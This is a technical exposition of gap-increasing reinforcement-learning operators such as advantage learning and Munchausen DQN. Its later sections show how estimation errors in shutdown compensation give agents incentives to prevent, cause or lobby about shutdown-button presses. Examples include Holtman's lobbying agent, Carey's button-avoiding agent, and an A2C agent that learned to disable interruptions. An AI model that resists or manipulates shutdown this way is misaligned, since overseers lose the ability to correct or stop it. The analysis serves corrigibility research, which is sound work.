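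Multiplying both gaps by the same factor would not move the switching point. With exact values, advantage learning with α = 0.1 widens every gap by only 11%. On the bicycle, it seemed slightly less stable than the consistent operator on the coarser grid, but it also beat the ordinary operator, so moving the switching points is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Lower values for bad actions also reduce the interpolated values at states where the surrounding grid points favour different actions, and these values enter the targets for later updates. Chance may also have contributed, since each plot shows only one trial.

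Later experiments used cells without interpolation, so the agent had a single greedy action for each cell. Lu and colleagues compared the operators in Q-learning on four control tasks, with 20 trials for each. On Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to climb a hill, trained agents averaged 129.9 steps with the ordinary operator and 127.6 with the consistent one. The standard deviations were above 30, so the difference could easily be due to chance. On Cart Pole, agents kept the pole up for an average of 183.7 steps with the ordinary operator and 184.1 with the consistent one, out of a possible 200.

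The consistent operator had a clearer lead on Lunar Lander, where each continuous feature was divided into only four intervals. Its average score was −188, compared with −242, but both scores are so low that neither agent probably landed well. On Acrobot, a two-link arm that must swing its free end up to a target height, the average action gap after 100,000 episodes was smaller with the consistent operator, at 0.126 compared with 0.144. Unfinished learning may explain this, because the value of a repeated bad action depends on its own current estimate and so approaches its final level slowly.

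Kadurha and colleagues also used cells without interpolation, and found "virtually identical" results for the two operators on Mountain Car, Cart Pole and Acrobot. This is roughly what the theory predicts, because within the cell model both operators eventually choose the same action in every cell, and there are no states between grid points where their policies could differ. On Cart Pole, Kadurha and colleagues divided each of the four features into 150 intervals. With cells that small, the agent would often leave its cell after a single step, so the action gaps would hardly grow.

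A neural network critic has no cells or interpolation weights from which to calculate the probability of returning to the same state. Bellemare and colleagues therefore replace γP with a constant α, which the designer must choose. This turns the operator back into advantage learning.

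## The family of gap-increasing operators and its tests

Advantage learning lowers the value of each suboptimal action by a fixed fraction of that action's shortfall, and the consistent Bellman operator uses a fraction that depends on the state and action. Bellemare and colleagues proved that many other fractions also work. The fraction can differ between actions and depend on the critic's current estimates, as long as it is never negative and stays below some limit smaller than 1.

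### The theorem

Let Q̂ be the current table of values, V̂(s) the largest entry in state s, and B(s, a) the ordinary Bellman update, R(s, a) + γE[V̂(s′)]. The theorem covers any operator whose new value for every state and action lies in the range

B(s, a) − α[V̂(s) − Q̂(s, a)] ≤ new value ≤ B(s, a)

where α is a gap weight from 0 up to but not including 1. Such an operator preserves optimality: from any starting table, the largest value in each state converges to the true V, and every suboptimal action ends up below it. The operator is also gap-increasing, so the final shortfalls are at least as large as the true ones. Both results assume that the critic can store every value exactly.

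The usual convergence proof relies on contraction, meaning that each update brings any two tables closer together, but advantage learning can push them apart. Let γ and α both be 0.9, and suppose a second table differs from the first by 1 in three places: it values the next state higher, the best action in the current state lower, and a worse action in the current state higher. After one update, the two values of the worse action differ by 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9, or 2.7.

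Bellemare and colleagues therefore follow only the largest value in each state:

1. The action with the highest Q̂ has no shortfall, so both ends of the range equal B. The operator gives this action its ordinary Bellman update.
2. As a result, a state's value can fall in one update by at most γ times the largest fall in the previous update. The possible falls shrink geometrically, and the sum of all the remaining ones approaches zero. Values that stay bounded and can hardly fall any further must settle.
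3. Let Q̂ and V̂ now stand for the limits. (If an action's value keeps moving, Q̂ is the highest level to which it keeps returning.) The lower end of the range gives (1 − α)Q̂ ≥ B − αV̂. Taking the largest value over the actions on both sides gives V̂ ≥ max B. The upper end gives V̂ ≤ max B. The two are therefore equal, which is the Bellman equation for state values, and V is its only solution.
4. No update exceeds the ordinary one, so a suboptimal action cannot end above its true value Q, which is below V.

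The published proof divides by 1 − α in the third step, so it does not cover α = 1. Bellemare and colleagues left this case open. *Unifying Value Iteration, Advantage Learning, and Dynamic Policy Programming* (Kozuno, Uchibe and Doya, 2017) showed that advantage learning with α = 1 still leads to an optimal greedy policy when the values are exact, but every update adds the true gap to the stored one, so the gaps grow forever.

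If several actions are optimal, the theorem guarantees the correct value for only one of them. In *Smoothing Advantage Learning*, Gan, Zhang and Tan (2022) proved the stronger result that, under advantage learning, every optimal action keeps the value V and the other actions keep their order. *A General Family of Robust Stochastic Operators for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) extends the family to operators with a random component, which preserve optimality and widen gaps in a stochastic sense.

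### Persistent and lazy operators

Advantage learning, as Bellemare and colleagues restate it, always uses the lower end of the range:

new value = B(s, a) − α[V̂(s) − Q̂(s, a)]

It has the same limit as Baird's original form, but the update no longer divides by a small number, which Bellemare and colleagues believe makes it more stable.

They also propose persistent advantage learning, for agents that act many times a second and should not keep switching between actions. It takes the larger of the advantage-learning value and the value of repeating the same action in the next state, R(s, a) + γE[Q̂(s′, a)]. Suppose an action has a stored value of 99, the best action in the state has 100, and the Bellman backup B is also 99. With α = 0.9, advantage learning lowers the action's value to 98.1. If repeating the action on the next step lowers the backup by only 0.2 compared with the best choice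 there, the persistent operator stores 98.8 instead.

The lazy operator leaves a value unchanged unless the update could affect the greedy policy. It keeps Q̂(s, a) if

Q̂(s, a) ≤ B(s, a) ≤ αV̂(s) + (1 − α)Q̂(s, a)

and otherwise uses B. With a stored value of 90, a best value of 100 and α = 0.9, it ignores any B between 90 and 99. Many different tables then satisfy the update, and the one it reaches depends on the starting values. A suboptimal action's stored value may therefore say little about how much reward that action would bring, even though the greedy policy is optimal.

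### Tests on Atari games

Bellemare and colleagues tested advantage learning and its persistent version on 60 Atari games by changing only the update rule in DQN. The agents chose an action every four frames, or 15 times a second, so a single action usually had little effect. The researchers chose α on five of the games and then ran the agents on the other 55.

In the main experiment, each agent trained for 100 million frames, with ten trials per game. On each frame, the game had a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of using the agent's choice. At the 99% confidence level, advantage learning scored significantly higher than DQN on 37 games, and persistent advantage learning did so on 35. Each scored significantly lower than DQN on one game. Persistent advantage learning beat plain advantage learning on 16 games and lost to it on 6.

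A second experiment used the original DQN settings, with 200 million frames, three trials and no random repetition. The median improvement over DQN was 8.4% for advantage learning and 9.1% for the persistent version, while the average improvements were 27.0% and 32.5%. A few large gains raised the averages. On Asterix, for example, the best scores were 6,075 for DQN, 12,852 for advantage learning and 19,565 for the persistent version. On Chopper Command, DQN reached 8,196 and the new operators scored below 6,000.

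The researchers also measured action gaps in Space Invaders. They recorded one game played by a trained DQN agent and evaluated the critics from all three methods on the states from that game. Both new operators gave much larger gaps than DQN, as the theorem would suggest. The measurement does not show whether their critics ranked the actions more accurately.

The new operators also gave lower state values, which Bellemare and colleagues considered more realistic. They suggest that wider gaps reduced overestimation bias. A critic that takes the largest of several noisy action-value estimates tends to overestimate the state's value, most of all when the actions are nearly equal. For two equal actions whose estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the larger estimate is too high by 0.56 on average. If one action is better by 3, with the same errors, the average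 overestimate is below 0.01.

In a 2017 paper, Kozuno and colleagues argue instead that advantage learning tends to overestimate values. In their test problem, going left led to a state with 100 actions, each with a mean reward of −0.1 and a variance of 1. Both advantage learning and ordinary value iteration overestimated the value of this state. Its actions were equally good, so there was no true gap for advantage learning to widen.

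### Which errors shrink relative to the gap

To see which errors grow as fast as the gap, consider one suboptimal action with a true shortfall of g, and hold the state value at its correct level. Let D be the shortfall in the critic's table, and suppose that an error e raises the action's value at each update. Advantage learning then replaces D by

g + αD − e

After many updates,

D = g(1 + α + α² + …) − (e₀ + αe₁ + α²e₂ + …)

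where e₀ is the latest error, e₁ the one before it, and so on. The first sum is g/(1 − α), the widened gap. The second depends on how the errors at different updates are related.

If the same error e occurs every time, the second sum is e/(1 − α), and D is (g − e)/(1 − α). The error grows by the same factor as the gap. With a true gap of 0.1, a repeated error of 0.5 and α = 0.9, the gap grows to 1 and the error to 5. The critic ranks the actions wrongly whenever e exceeds g, as it would with the ordinary operator.

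If the errors are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, they partly cancel. The variance of the second sum is σ²(1 + α² + α⁴ + …), so its standard deviation is σ/√(1 − α²). At α = 0.9, this is 2.3σ, while the gap has grown tenfold. Dividing by 10 to return to the original scale gives a standard deviation of 0.23σ, the same as that of the average of 19 independent samples.

An error that affects only the values the agent reads when it acts, and not later updates, does not grow, so it shrinks relative to the gap by the full factor of 10.

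| Error in the action's value | Growth of the error at α = 0.9 | Growth of the gap | Error relative to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated at every update | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Independent at every update | 2.3 | 10 | 0.23 |
| Present only when the agent acts | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |

An ordinary critic can reduce independent noise just as well by learning more slowly. Multiplying the update for D by 1 − α shows that the rescaled gap, (1 − α)D, moves a fraction 1 − α of the way towards g − e with each update. When α = 0.9, an ordinary critic with a learning rate of 0.1 does the same. However, advantage learning averages only the differences between actions, while the state value can still change at full speed.

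DQN chooses actions with a network that changes constantly, but computes its targets from a copy, which Bellemare and colleagues refreshed every 10,000 steps. Errors that appear and disappear between refreshes can therefore change the agent's choice without entering the targets. This may help explain why advantage learning reduced policy churn in the experiments by Schaul and colleagues. It also fits Bellemare and colleagues' observation that their operators performed worse with a correction computed from the constantly changing network.

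A critic with limited capacity may instead lose part of the gap whenever it fits new targets. If it captures a fraction c of the gap in its targets, the stored gap settles where D = c(g + αD), which gives

D = cg / (1 − cα)

At α = 0.9, a critic that captures half the gap ends with a gap of 0.91g, compared with 0.5g under the ordinary operator. A critic that captures a tenth ends with 0.11g instead of 0.1g. Advantage learning therefore helps least when the critic has lost nearly all of the gap, unless the critic captures a larger share as the gap grows.

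### Published error bounds

The 2017 analysis by Kozuno and colleagues covers whole environments, in which state values change during learning and errors can occur anywhere. Their bound on the loss of the resulting policy contains weighted averages of the errors, with the same weights as in the calculation for one action, proportional to 1, α, α² and so on, going back from the most recent update. Averaging doesn't change a repeated error, so in the long run its contribution to the bound is the same for every α below 1.

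A larger α also makes the effect of a single large error on the critic fade more slowly. With γ = 0.99, the formula from Kozuno and colleagues gives an error from the first update 0.7% of its original weight after 500 more updates if α is 0 or 0.9, but 20% if α is 1. They warn that errors from the limits of the critic, or from data that cover only some of the states, may then accumulate.

*Theoretical Analysis of Efficiency and Robustness of Softmax and Gap-Increasing Operators* (Kozuno, Uchibe and Doya, 2019) draws the same distinction between kinds of error. Gap-increasing operators that use the largest action value withstand random errors but not non-random ones. Softmax operators replace the largest value with a smoothed version that also depends on the other actions' values. Used alone, they are less sensitive to all types of error but may end with a poorer policy. Kozuno and colleagues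 found that combining softmax and gap-increasing updates was much more effective.

### Munchausen learning

Vieillard, Pietquin and Geist (2020), in *Munchausen Reinforcement Learning*, turned this combination into a practical agent. The name refers to Baron Munchausen, who pulls himself out of a swamp by his own hair, because the agent learns partly from its own current policy. It gives each action a probability π(a|s) proportional to exp(Q̂(s, a)/τ), where the temperature τ controls how strongly it favours the best action. It then adds

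ατ ln π(a|s)

to every reward. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, and it is lowest for the actions the agent considers worst. In fact, τ ln π(a|s) equals Q̂(s, a) minus a smoothed maximum over the actions, so the extra term is a soft version of the correction in advantage learning. As τ approaches zero, the method becomes advantage learning.

Vieillard and colleagues show that this update also penalises large changes in the policy from one iteration to the next. A result from Vieillard, Kozuno and colleagues (2020), in *Leverage the Average*, then gives a bound in which errors at different updates can cancel. For α below 1, the bound contains a moving average of the errors,

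(1 − α)(e₀ + αe₁ + α²e₂ + …)

which again reduces independent noise to 0.23 of its size at α = 0.9 and leaves a constant error unchanged. At α = 1, all errors have equal weight.

According to the paper's theorem, the method multiplies action gaps by (1 + α)/(1 − α), which is 19 at α = 0.9. However, the limit in the proof is 1 + α/(1 − α), or 1/(1 − α), so the correct factor is 10, as in advantage learning. These are the gaps of a slightly different problem, which also rewards the agent for keeping its policy random.

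Vieillard and colleagues added the term to DQN and trained the resulting agent, M-DQN, on 60 Atari games for 200 million frames, with three random seeds. M-DQN improved on DQN in 53 games and raised the median score from 71% to 124% of the human score. Part of the gain came from replacing DQN's optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights, with the newer Adam. When the other agents also used Adam, advantage learning did better overall than DQN, and M-DQN did better than both. Advantage learning therefore still improved on DQN when DQN was stronger than the version Bellemare and colleagues had used.

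On Asterix, advantage learning produced larger gaps than M-DQN but scored only about 13,000, compared with 20,000 for M-DQN and 15,000 for DQN with Adam. Vieillard and colleagues suggest that having gaps of similar size across states may matter more than having large gaps, as van Seijen and colleagues had proposed, but they caution that one game is not enough to draw conclusions.

In M-DQN, Vieillard and colleagues keep τ ln π(a|s) from falling below −1 to avoid numerical problems. This limit may also help to equalise the gaps. If we ignore the temperature, a true gap of g settles at 10g when g is below 0.1 and at g + 0.9 when it is larger. A gap of 0.01 grows to 0.1 and a gap of 1 grows to 1.9, so the ratio between them falls from 100 to 19.

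### Incorrect action gaps

Advantage learning measures each action's shortfall from the action that currently looks best, so if the critic ranks the wrong action first, the operator lowers the right action's update. Suppose the right action has a stored value of 90 and the wrong one 100, while ordinary Bellman updates would give them 100 and 99, correcting the order in one update. With α = 0.9, advantage learning moves the right action only to 100 − 0.9 × 10 = 91. If the Bellman updates stay at 100 and 99, the right action takes seven updates to overtake the wrong one. The theorem does not rule out such delays because it concerns only the limit.

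Zhang, Gan and Tan (2022), in *Robust Action Gap Increasing with Clipped Advantage Learning*, derived a bound on the loss that includes this cost. Let Δₖ be the largest amount, over all states, by which the critic places the truly best action below its current favourite after k updates. Compared with the bound for the ordinary operator, the bound after K updates has an extra term proportional to

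α(Δ_{K−1} + γΔ_{K−2} + γ²Δ_{K−3} + …)

The extra term is zero only if the critic has ranked the best action first throughout. A larger bound need not mean a larger loss, so they also measured the delay in a chain of 11 states. The agent earned 1 per step on the right, lost 1 on most of the left, and earned 3 at the far left end. Each move went in the intended direction 70% of the time. Going left was always optimal, but after ten updates the critic still favoured going right in seven states.

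With γ and α both 0.99, the ordinary operator found the optimal policy after 78 updates and advantage learning after 138. By the 500th update, the average gap was 1.65 for the ordinary operator and 163.33 for advantage learning. These calculations used a perfect model and a table, so they had no estimation errors. The test therefore shows how much widening the gap delays finding the optimal policy, but not whether wider gaps protect against such errors.

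Gan and colleagues call the problem "incorrect action gaps". When they trained advantage learning with α = 0.9 on a simplified version of Asterix, the gaps became very large early in training and shrank later. This fits the explanation, although we cannot tell from a measured gap whether the critic ranks the right action first. They also found that increasing α to widen the gaps did not improve performance.

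### Smoothing and clipping the update

The remedy that Gan and colleagues propose, smoothing advantage learning, moves each value only part of the way towards the ordinary Bellman update before applying the correction:

new value = (1 − ω)Q̂ + ωB − α(V̂ − Q̂)

The new parameter ω must be larger than α, and the final gap is ω/(ω − α) times the true one. With α = 0.9 and ω = 0.95, gaps grow 19-fold instead of tenfold.

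In the calculation for a single action, smoothing has the same effect on relative error as raising α to 1 − ω + α, which is 0.95 in this example. After rescaling, independent noise falls to 0.16 of its size, but a repeated error still grows along with the gap. When errors have a fixed maximum size, Gan and colleagues derive a smaller error bound than for advantage learning, but learning is slower. The two bounds differ most early in training and approach the same value in the long run.

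They compared the methods on five simplified Atari games and a lunar-landing task, with five runs each:

| Task | DQN | Advantage learning | M-DQN | Smoothed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | 189 | 225 | 220 | 234 |
| Asterix | 22.2 | 21.1 | 25.8 | 35.4 |
| Breakout | 18.9 | 20.3 | 28.7 | 27.0 |
| Space Invaders | 87 | 107 | 110 | 156 |
| Seaquest | 25.3 | 28.3 | 41.2 | 34.7 |
| Freeway | 60.8 | 61.3 | 61.5 | 61.1 |

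The smoothed version beat advantage learning on every task except Freeway, where all the methods scored about the same. It learned more slowly at first but overtook the others later. It also had larger gaps than advantage learning in Asterix and Space Invaders, the two games where Gan and colleagues reported gaps for the compared methods. Its lead may be partly due to tuning, because Gan and colleagues selected the best parameters for each task from six combinations for the smoothed version and four values of α for advantage learning.

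Zhang and colleagues instead switch the correction off when the gap is already large. Their clipped operator applies it only if

(Q̂ − L) / (V̂ − L) ≥ c

where L is a lower bound on the values and c is a threshold between 0 and 1. With L = 0, a best value of 100 and c = 0.95, the operator widens the gap only for actions worth at least 95. In the example with stored values of 90 and 100, it would use the ordinary update and correct the order at once. If the critic wrongly valued the right action at 99 instead, the clip would have no effect. It therefore gives no protection when the critic has ranked two nearly equal actions in the wrong order.

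In the 11-state chain, the clipped operator found the optimal policy after 113 updates and ended with an average gap of 15.71, between the other two operators on both measures. Zhang and colleagues then tested it on five simplified Atari games and a helicopter game, with five random seeds. It improved on DQN by an average of 46%, compared with 20% for advantage learning and 44% for M-DQN. Almost two thirds of its lead over advantage learning came from Breakout. On 12 full Atari games with three seeds, it beat advantage learning on nine, but Zhang and colleagues chose c separately for each game.

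Adding the clip to persistent advantage learning and M-DQN helped less. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because both methods already limit indiscriminate widening of the action gap, the first by sometimes choosing the higher value and the second by bounding its correction.

### Continuous actions

A more recent test shows what can happen without such a bound. Iwaki (2025), in *Mirror Descent Actor Critic via Bounded Advantage Learning*, applied the Munchausen idea to simulated robots with continuous actions, such as the forces at their joints. The agent cannot list every action, so it draws actions from a normal distribution learned by a second network, the actor. The log of this distribution's density at action a replaces ln π(a|s) in the reward.

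This logarithm can be very large in magnitude. If the actor has narrowed its distribution to a standard deviation of 0.01, an older action 0.5 from the centre has a log-density of about −1,250. The critic learns from stored experience, so it trains on many such actions. The gap weight, which Iwaki calls β, was also very high, at 1 − (1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99, this is 0.9999, and an unbounded operator with exact values would widen gaps 10,000-fold.

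The unbounded version performed poorly across six simulated robot tasks. In the task Iwaki examined in detail, the log-density terms soon became much larger than the rewards, and Iwaki suggests that they obscured the information about reward. Preventing the actor's distribution from becoming so narrow did not solve the problem, because the temperature, which the agent also adjusted during training, grew out of control.

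Iwaki then passed each log-density term, already multiplied by the temperature, through tanh, which keeps it between −1 and 1. The terms stopped exploding and the agent learned successfully. With a suitable bounding function, it outperformed strong methods that had no such term or rewarded only randomness in the policy. Based on analysis, Iwaki recommends bounding the terms for both the current and next actions, whereas M-DQN bounds only the first.

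## Errors in a compensation computed from two learned values

Gap-increasing operators help a critic rank the actions in a state. For compensation, the size of a difference matters as well as its direction. The compensation is V₀ − V₁, where V₀ is the agent's value if nobody presses the button and V₁ is its value after a press. If the critic's estimates of these are wrong by e₀ and e₁, the agent computes

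(V₀ + e₀) − (V₁ + e₁) = (V₀ − V₁) + (e₀ − e₁)

The residual incentive δ is the compensation the agent receives minus the amount that would make it indifferent, so here δ = e₀ − e₁.

### The error in a difference

Let σ₀ and σ₁ be the standard deviations of the two errors. Let ρ be their correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely they rise and fall together. Then

variance of δ = σ₀² + σ₁² − 2ρσ₀σ₁

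If the errors are independent, ρ is zero and their variances add, even though the agent subtracts the values. A positive correlation reduces the variance of the difference, and a negative one increases it. An error common to both values cancels, which is why raising all values by 100 made little difference in the tests by van Seijen and colleagues. A constant error in only one value goes into δ in full.

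Suppose an agent earns 1 per step, with γ = 0.99. If it keeps running, V₀ is 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100. Pressing the button pauses it for two steps without reward, and then it resumes. V₁ is therefore 0.99² × 100, or 98.01, and the exact compensation is 1.99.

Suppose the critic's estimates have independent errors of 1%, so σ₀ is 1 and σ₁ is 0.98. The variance of δ is 1 + 0.96 = 1.96, so its standard deviation is 1.40, or 70% of the compensation. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the computed compensation is negative about 8% of the time. A negative compensation penalizes the agent for a pause that already reduces its reward.

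With no compensation, δ would be −1.99 every time. The root-mean-square error of the computed compensation reaches 1.99 when the critic's errors are about 1.4%. If the critic is less accurate than that, the designer would get closer to indifference, on this measure, by omitting the compensation.

Correlated errors make the result much better:

| Correlation between the errors | Standard deviation of δ | Share of the compensation |
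|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.40 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 50% |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 16% |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 7% |
| 1 | 0.02 | 1% |

If a single network estimates both values, their errors may well be highly correlated, because a paused agent's surroundings look much like a running agent's. The correlation is probably lower if the agent behaves very differently after a press, or if the designers train a separate critic on a separate shutdown reward.

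The two values can also be learned from different amounts of data. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, write utility indifference as an algorithm, using the compensation from Soares and colleagues. They prove that it leads to appropriate shutdown behaviour under several conditions, including that both instructions have some chance of occurring whatever the agent does.

An agent that learns one value from runs with a shutdown request and the other from runs without needs requests to be reasonably common to estimate the compensation well. Suppose it has 10,000 runs, the human requests shutdown in 1% of them, and total reward has a standard deviation of 10 across runs. The average over the 9,900 runs without a request has a standard error of about 0.1, while the average over the 100 runs with a request has a standard error of 1. Nearly all of the error in the compensation comes from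 those 100 runs.

If shutdown is permanent and the designers set its value to zero, the critic estimates only V₀. The compensation is then 100, and a 1% error in V₀ shifts it by 1. The relative error falls from 70% to 1%, but the absolute error hardly changes. Intermediate pauses fit the same pattern. For a pause of 100 steps, the compensation is 63.4, and independent errors of 1% give δ a standard deviation of 1.06.

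### The residual incentive

To see which kind of error affects behaviour, let q be the probability of a press. Without a press, the agent gets V₀. With a press, it gets V₁ plus the exact compensation plus δ, which adds up to V₀ + δ. Its expected value is

(1 − q)V₀ + q(V₀ + δ) = V₀ + qδ

An action that changes the press probability by Δ therefore gains the agent δΔ. The agent takes that action if the gain exceeds the reward it loses by interfering. It has an incentive to cause a press if δ is positive and to prevent one if δ is negative. Because the gain doesn't depend on the size of the compensation, only the absolute error matters.

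Suppose a press has a 50% chance of happening, and the agent can make it certain or impossible at a cost of 0.1. This is a tenth of one step's reward, the same fraction that lobbying cost in Holtman's factory. Since Δ is 0.5 in either direction, the agent interferes whenever δ is above 0.2 or below −0.2. With normally distributed errors, the chances are:

| Case | Compensation | Standard deviation of δ | Chance that the agent interferes |
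|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step pause, independent errors | 1.99 | 1.40 | 89% |
| Two-step pause, correlation of 0.95 | 1.99 | 0.31 | 52% |
| Permanent shutdown | 100 | 1.00 | 84% |

Even the correlated errors, which almost never give the compensation the wrong sign, lead to interference about half the time. To reduce the chance of interference to 5% for the pause, the critic would need independent errors of about 0.07%. Alternatively, the designers could make the agent lose more reward by interfering. If it lost 1.4, which is less than the reward from a step and a half, it would interfere about 5% of the time with the original 1% errors.

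Holtman recommends this kind of protection and describes one way to build it. A remote operations centre regularly sends the agent a signed message that permits it to keep using its normal reward function. If the messages stop, the agent treats this as a button press. The agent would have to break the encryption or steal the key to disable the button, and both would take substantial resources.

Thornley's theorem about shutdown covers the case in which interference carries no penalty. In Thorstad's account, it assumes that the agent cares only about the outcomes that may follow, not about how it has treated the button. Any nonzero δ then makes the agent interfere.

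In Holtman's simulations, a small incentive can decide what an agent that plans perfectly does. In one, the agent receives the exact compensation and can press or disable the button in the third step, which may change that step's car production. The agent leaves the button alone if production would fall by 1%, presses or disables it if production would rise by 1%, and is indifferent between all three options if production would stay the same. Normal production is worth 20 per step, so the 1% change is worth 0.2. Continuing to build petrol cars is worth at most 200, so a 0.1% error in that value could create an equally large incentive.

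In the other simulation, Holtman gave the agent nine tenths of the exact compensation. The agent used two steps to lobby for a later press, which delayed the press from the end of step 6 to the end of step 8. Holtman reduced the compensation because a fully compensated agent was indifferent between building a second assembly line that it could stop and one that it could not. The reduction made the agent prefer the one it could stop.

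The relative error does matter if the agent can trigger the same pause repeatedly. Suppose δ is 0.5, so each two-step pause gives the agent 2.49 instead of 1.99. One extra pause gains the agent only 0.5. But an agent that presses the button again as soon as each pause ends receives 2.49 every two steps, which is worth 2.49/(1 − 0.9801), or about 125, compared with 100 for working. The 25% excess in each compensation has therefore raised the value of the agent's best policy by 25%.

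### Carey's examples

A trivial side benefit from avoiding the button can also make the compensation fail. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows this with an agent that tries to learn what a human wants. There is a 10% chance that a programming error has given the agent the wrong reward function. In half of those cases, the error makes it cause a loss of 50 unless the human can shut it down. This loss averages 2.5 over all cases, and no outcome is worth more than 2 to the human, so the human expects to lose unless the shutdown instruction works, in which case the human can expect to gain 0.9.

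The agent has to obey a shutdown instruction once it reaches the button state, but it may be able to avoid that state. Carey considers several rewards for shutting down. If the reward is large and fixed, the agent shuts down even when its reward function is correct, so the human gains nothing.

Under a simple version of utility indifference, the agent instead receives the reward it would have expected from the button state onwards. If a detour around the button state slightly reduces the agent's reward, the agent enters that state and the human can shut it down. If the detour slightly increases its reward, the agent avoids the button state, and no instructions from the human can make the expected outcome positive. Carey considers a small increase just as realistic as a small reduction, because the agent might find another use for the button's physical or computing resources.

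The designers could include this gain in the compensation by setting it to what the agent would expect to receive if it avoided shutdown altogether. The agent is then exactly indifferent, which often leaves its choice undefined. Carey considers letting the human break ties, but the agent would then defer to the human whenever its actions could change the probability of shutdown, so there would be little point in giving it autonomy. Carey leaves the problem unresolved.

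Carey's agent computes its expected rewards exactly from its reward function, so the examples don't test a learned critic. But an estimation error could have the same effect as the detour's side benefit. If the detour lowers the agent's reward by 0.1 and the agent is certain the human will shut it down, compensation that is more than 0.1 too low is enough to make it avoid the button state.

### When one critic does both jobs

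These calculations compare the payment with the true values, which a learning agent does not have. If the same critic sets the compensation and chooses the actions, its errors cancel. Suppose it estimates V₀ as 101 and V₁ as 97. It then sets the compensation at 4, about twice the correct amount. The agent values a press at 97 + 4 = 101, the same as its estimate for not pressing. So δ is zero under the agent's estimates, although it is 2.01 under the true values.

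The main reply to the argument that estimation errors undermine indifference is that designers only need a critic that the agent uses consistently, even if it is inaccurate. This reply rests on Armstrong and O'Rourke's requirement that designers compute the compensation in the agent's own model.

The reply works best for an agent that plans by calculation. Such an agent predicts the press, looks up V₁, adds the payment and compares the total with V₀. Large errors in its estimates may make it do its ordinary work badly, but it calculates no benefit from changing the probability of a press.

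Many learning agents do not calculate the value of a press in this way. In actor-critic agents, one part of a neural network chooses actions and another predicts reward. Hudson (2025) argues in *Corrigibility Transformation* that when both parts have access to the same information and processing, it is reasonable to treat the critic's predictions as the actor's beliefs. This supports the reply, but it is an interpretation of the network and does not guarantee that the actor's choices will match the critic's predictions.

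### How the errors return

The cancellation can fail if the agent receives the compensation as real reward and learns from it. In the example above, the agent receives a payment of 4 after a press, followed by rewards worth 98.01, for a total of 102.01. Without a press, it receives 100. If the payment stays at 4, the agent will learn from further training that a press is worth 2.01 more and start to seek one.

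If the agent recalculates the payment before every press, errors that vary randomly between presses average out, and the agent learns that a press brings no gain. But a persistent error, such as one caused by the critic's limited capacity, produces a persistent δ that more training on the payments makes easier to detect.

A critic that counts the payments as ordinary reward can also keep its own mistake alive. Suppose it values every running state at 120 instead of 100. It then values the pause at 0.9801 × 120, or 117.6, and sets the payment at 2.4. The agent compares two options:

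- Pressing brings 2.4 plus 117.6, which is 120.
- Working brings 1 + 0.99 × 120, which is 119.8.

The agent presses, receives exactly what the critic predicted, and so does not revise its estimate. Any estimate above 100 persists in this way. An estimate below 100 does not, because working then looks better than pressing, and the reward from working raises the estimate.

A small penalty for pressing limits the damage. If the penalty is 0.1, pressing beats working only when the estimate is above 110, and each press returns 0.1 less than predicted. The estimate therefore drifts down to 110, the agent goes back to work, and the rest of the error disappears. Designers can also avoid the loop by training the estimate of V₀ on the task reward alone.

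An agent that can choose when to cause a press may also look for states where the critic's errors make the compensation too large. Suppose δ has mean zero and a standard deviation of 1.40, and is independent across ten states. The largest of the ten values is then about 2.15 on average, which is more than the exact compensation. Holtman similarly warns that an agent with an imperfect model of the world has an incentive to find and exploit errors in the weak parts of its model, unless it discounts uncertain predictions.

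The errors also return if one critic sets the payment and another chooses the actions. This could happen if the designers calculate the compensation with a frozen copy of the network, or with a separate critic that they can inspect. The agent then perceives a residual incentive equal to the payment minus the difference between its own two estimates. If the errors in the two critics' differences are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1.40, the residual incentive has a standard deviation of 1.98. The errors' correlation would have to reach 0.99 to reduce this to 0.20.

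A perfect separate critic would not solve the problem. The compensation would be exactly 1.99, which makes the agent indifferent by the true values, but an agent whose own estimates are 101 and 97 would need 4 to be indifferent by those estimates. It would therefore have a reason to prevent the press.

### Agents that need no compensation

Some learners avoid the subtraction because their compensation is zero. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong study interruptions, in which operators temporarily override an agent's actions but leave its reward function unchanged. They ask whether an agent that is interrupted many times still learns to act as if it will not be interrupted again.

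In one of their examples, with γ = 0.5, an agent can stay in one state and earn 0.9 per step, which is worth 1.8, or take a route through a second state and earn 1 per step, which is worth 2. If operators interrupt the agent in the second state at least half of the time, and it earns nothing on interrupted steps, this route is worth at most 1.75. An agent that counts the interruptions as part of its task will therefore stay in the first state.

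Sarsa, a standard learning method, does count them, because its target uses the action that the agent actually takes next. Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, whatever the operators then make the agent do. It is an off-policy method, meaning that it can learn the value of one policy while following another. Overriding its actions does not change its estimate, so Armstrong's formula gives a compensation of zero. Armstrong and O'Rourke also work out the correction that Sarsa needs. If the agent would have taken action b in the next state s′ and the operators make it take c, the correction to one update is

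ηγ [ Q̂(s′, b) − Q̂(s′, c) ]

where η is the step size. This is again a difference between two learned values, but its errors do no harm. The ordinary Sarsa update already contains ηγQ̂(s′, c), so adding the correction removes that term and puts ηγQ̂(s′, b) in its place. Any error in the value of the forced action cancels. Orseau and Armstrong get the same result by having Sarsa learn from an action chosen by its own policy instead of the forced one.

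Whether a pause needs compensation depends on how the designers implement it. If a press overrides the agent's actions for two steps, Q-learning ignores the override and values the paused state at 100. If a press changes the environment so that no action earns anything for two steps, Q-learning learns a value of 98.01, which gives the agent a reason to avoid the press. A shutdown that gives the agent a new reward function also needs compensation, because the two values then measure different rewards.

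Trained agents have shown the predicted contrast. *AI Safety Gridworlds (2017)* includes a test in which an agent can press a button to disable interruptions. A2C, an on-policy method, learned to press the button, while Rainbow, an extended version of DQN, was indifferent to the interruptions. Neither agent received compensation, so the test does not show what happens when a compensation contains errors.

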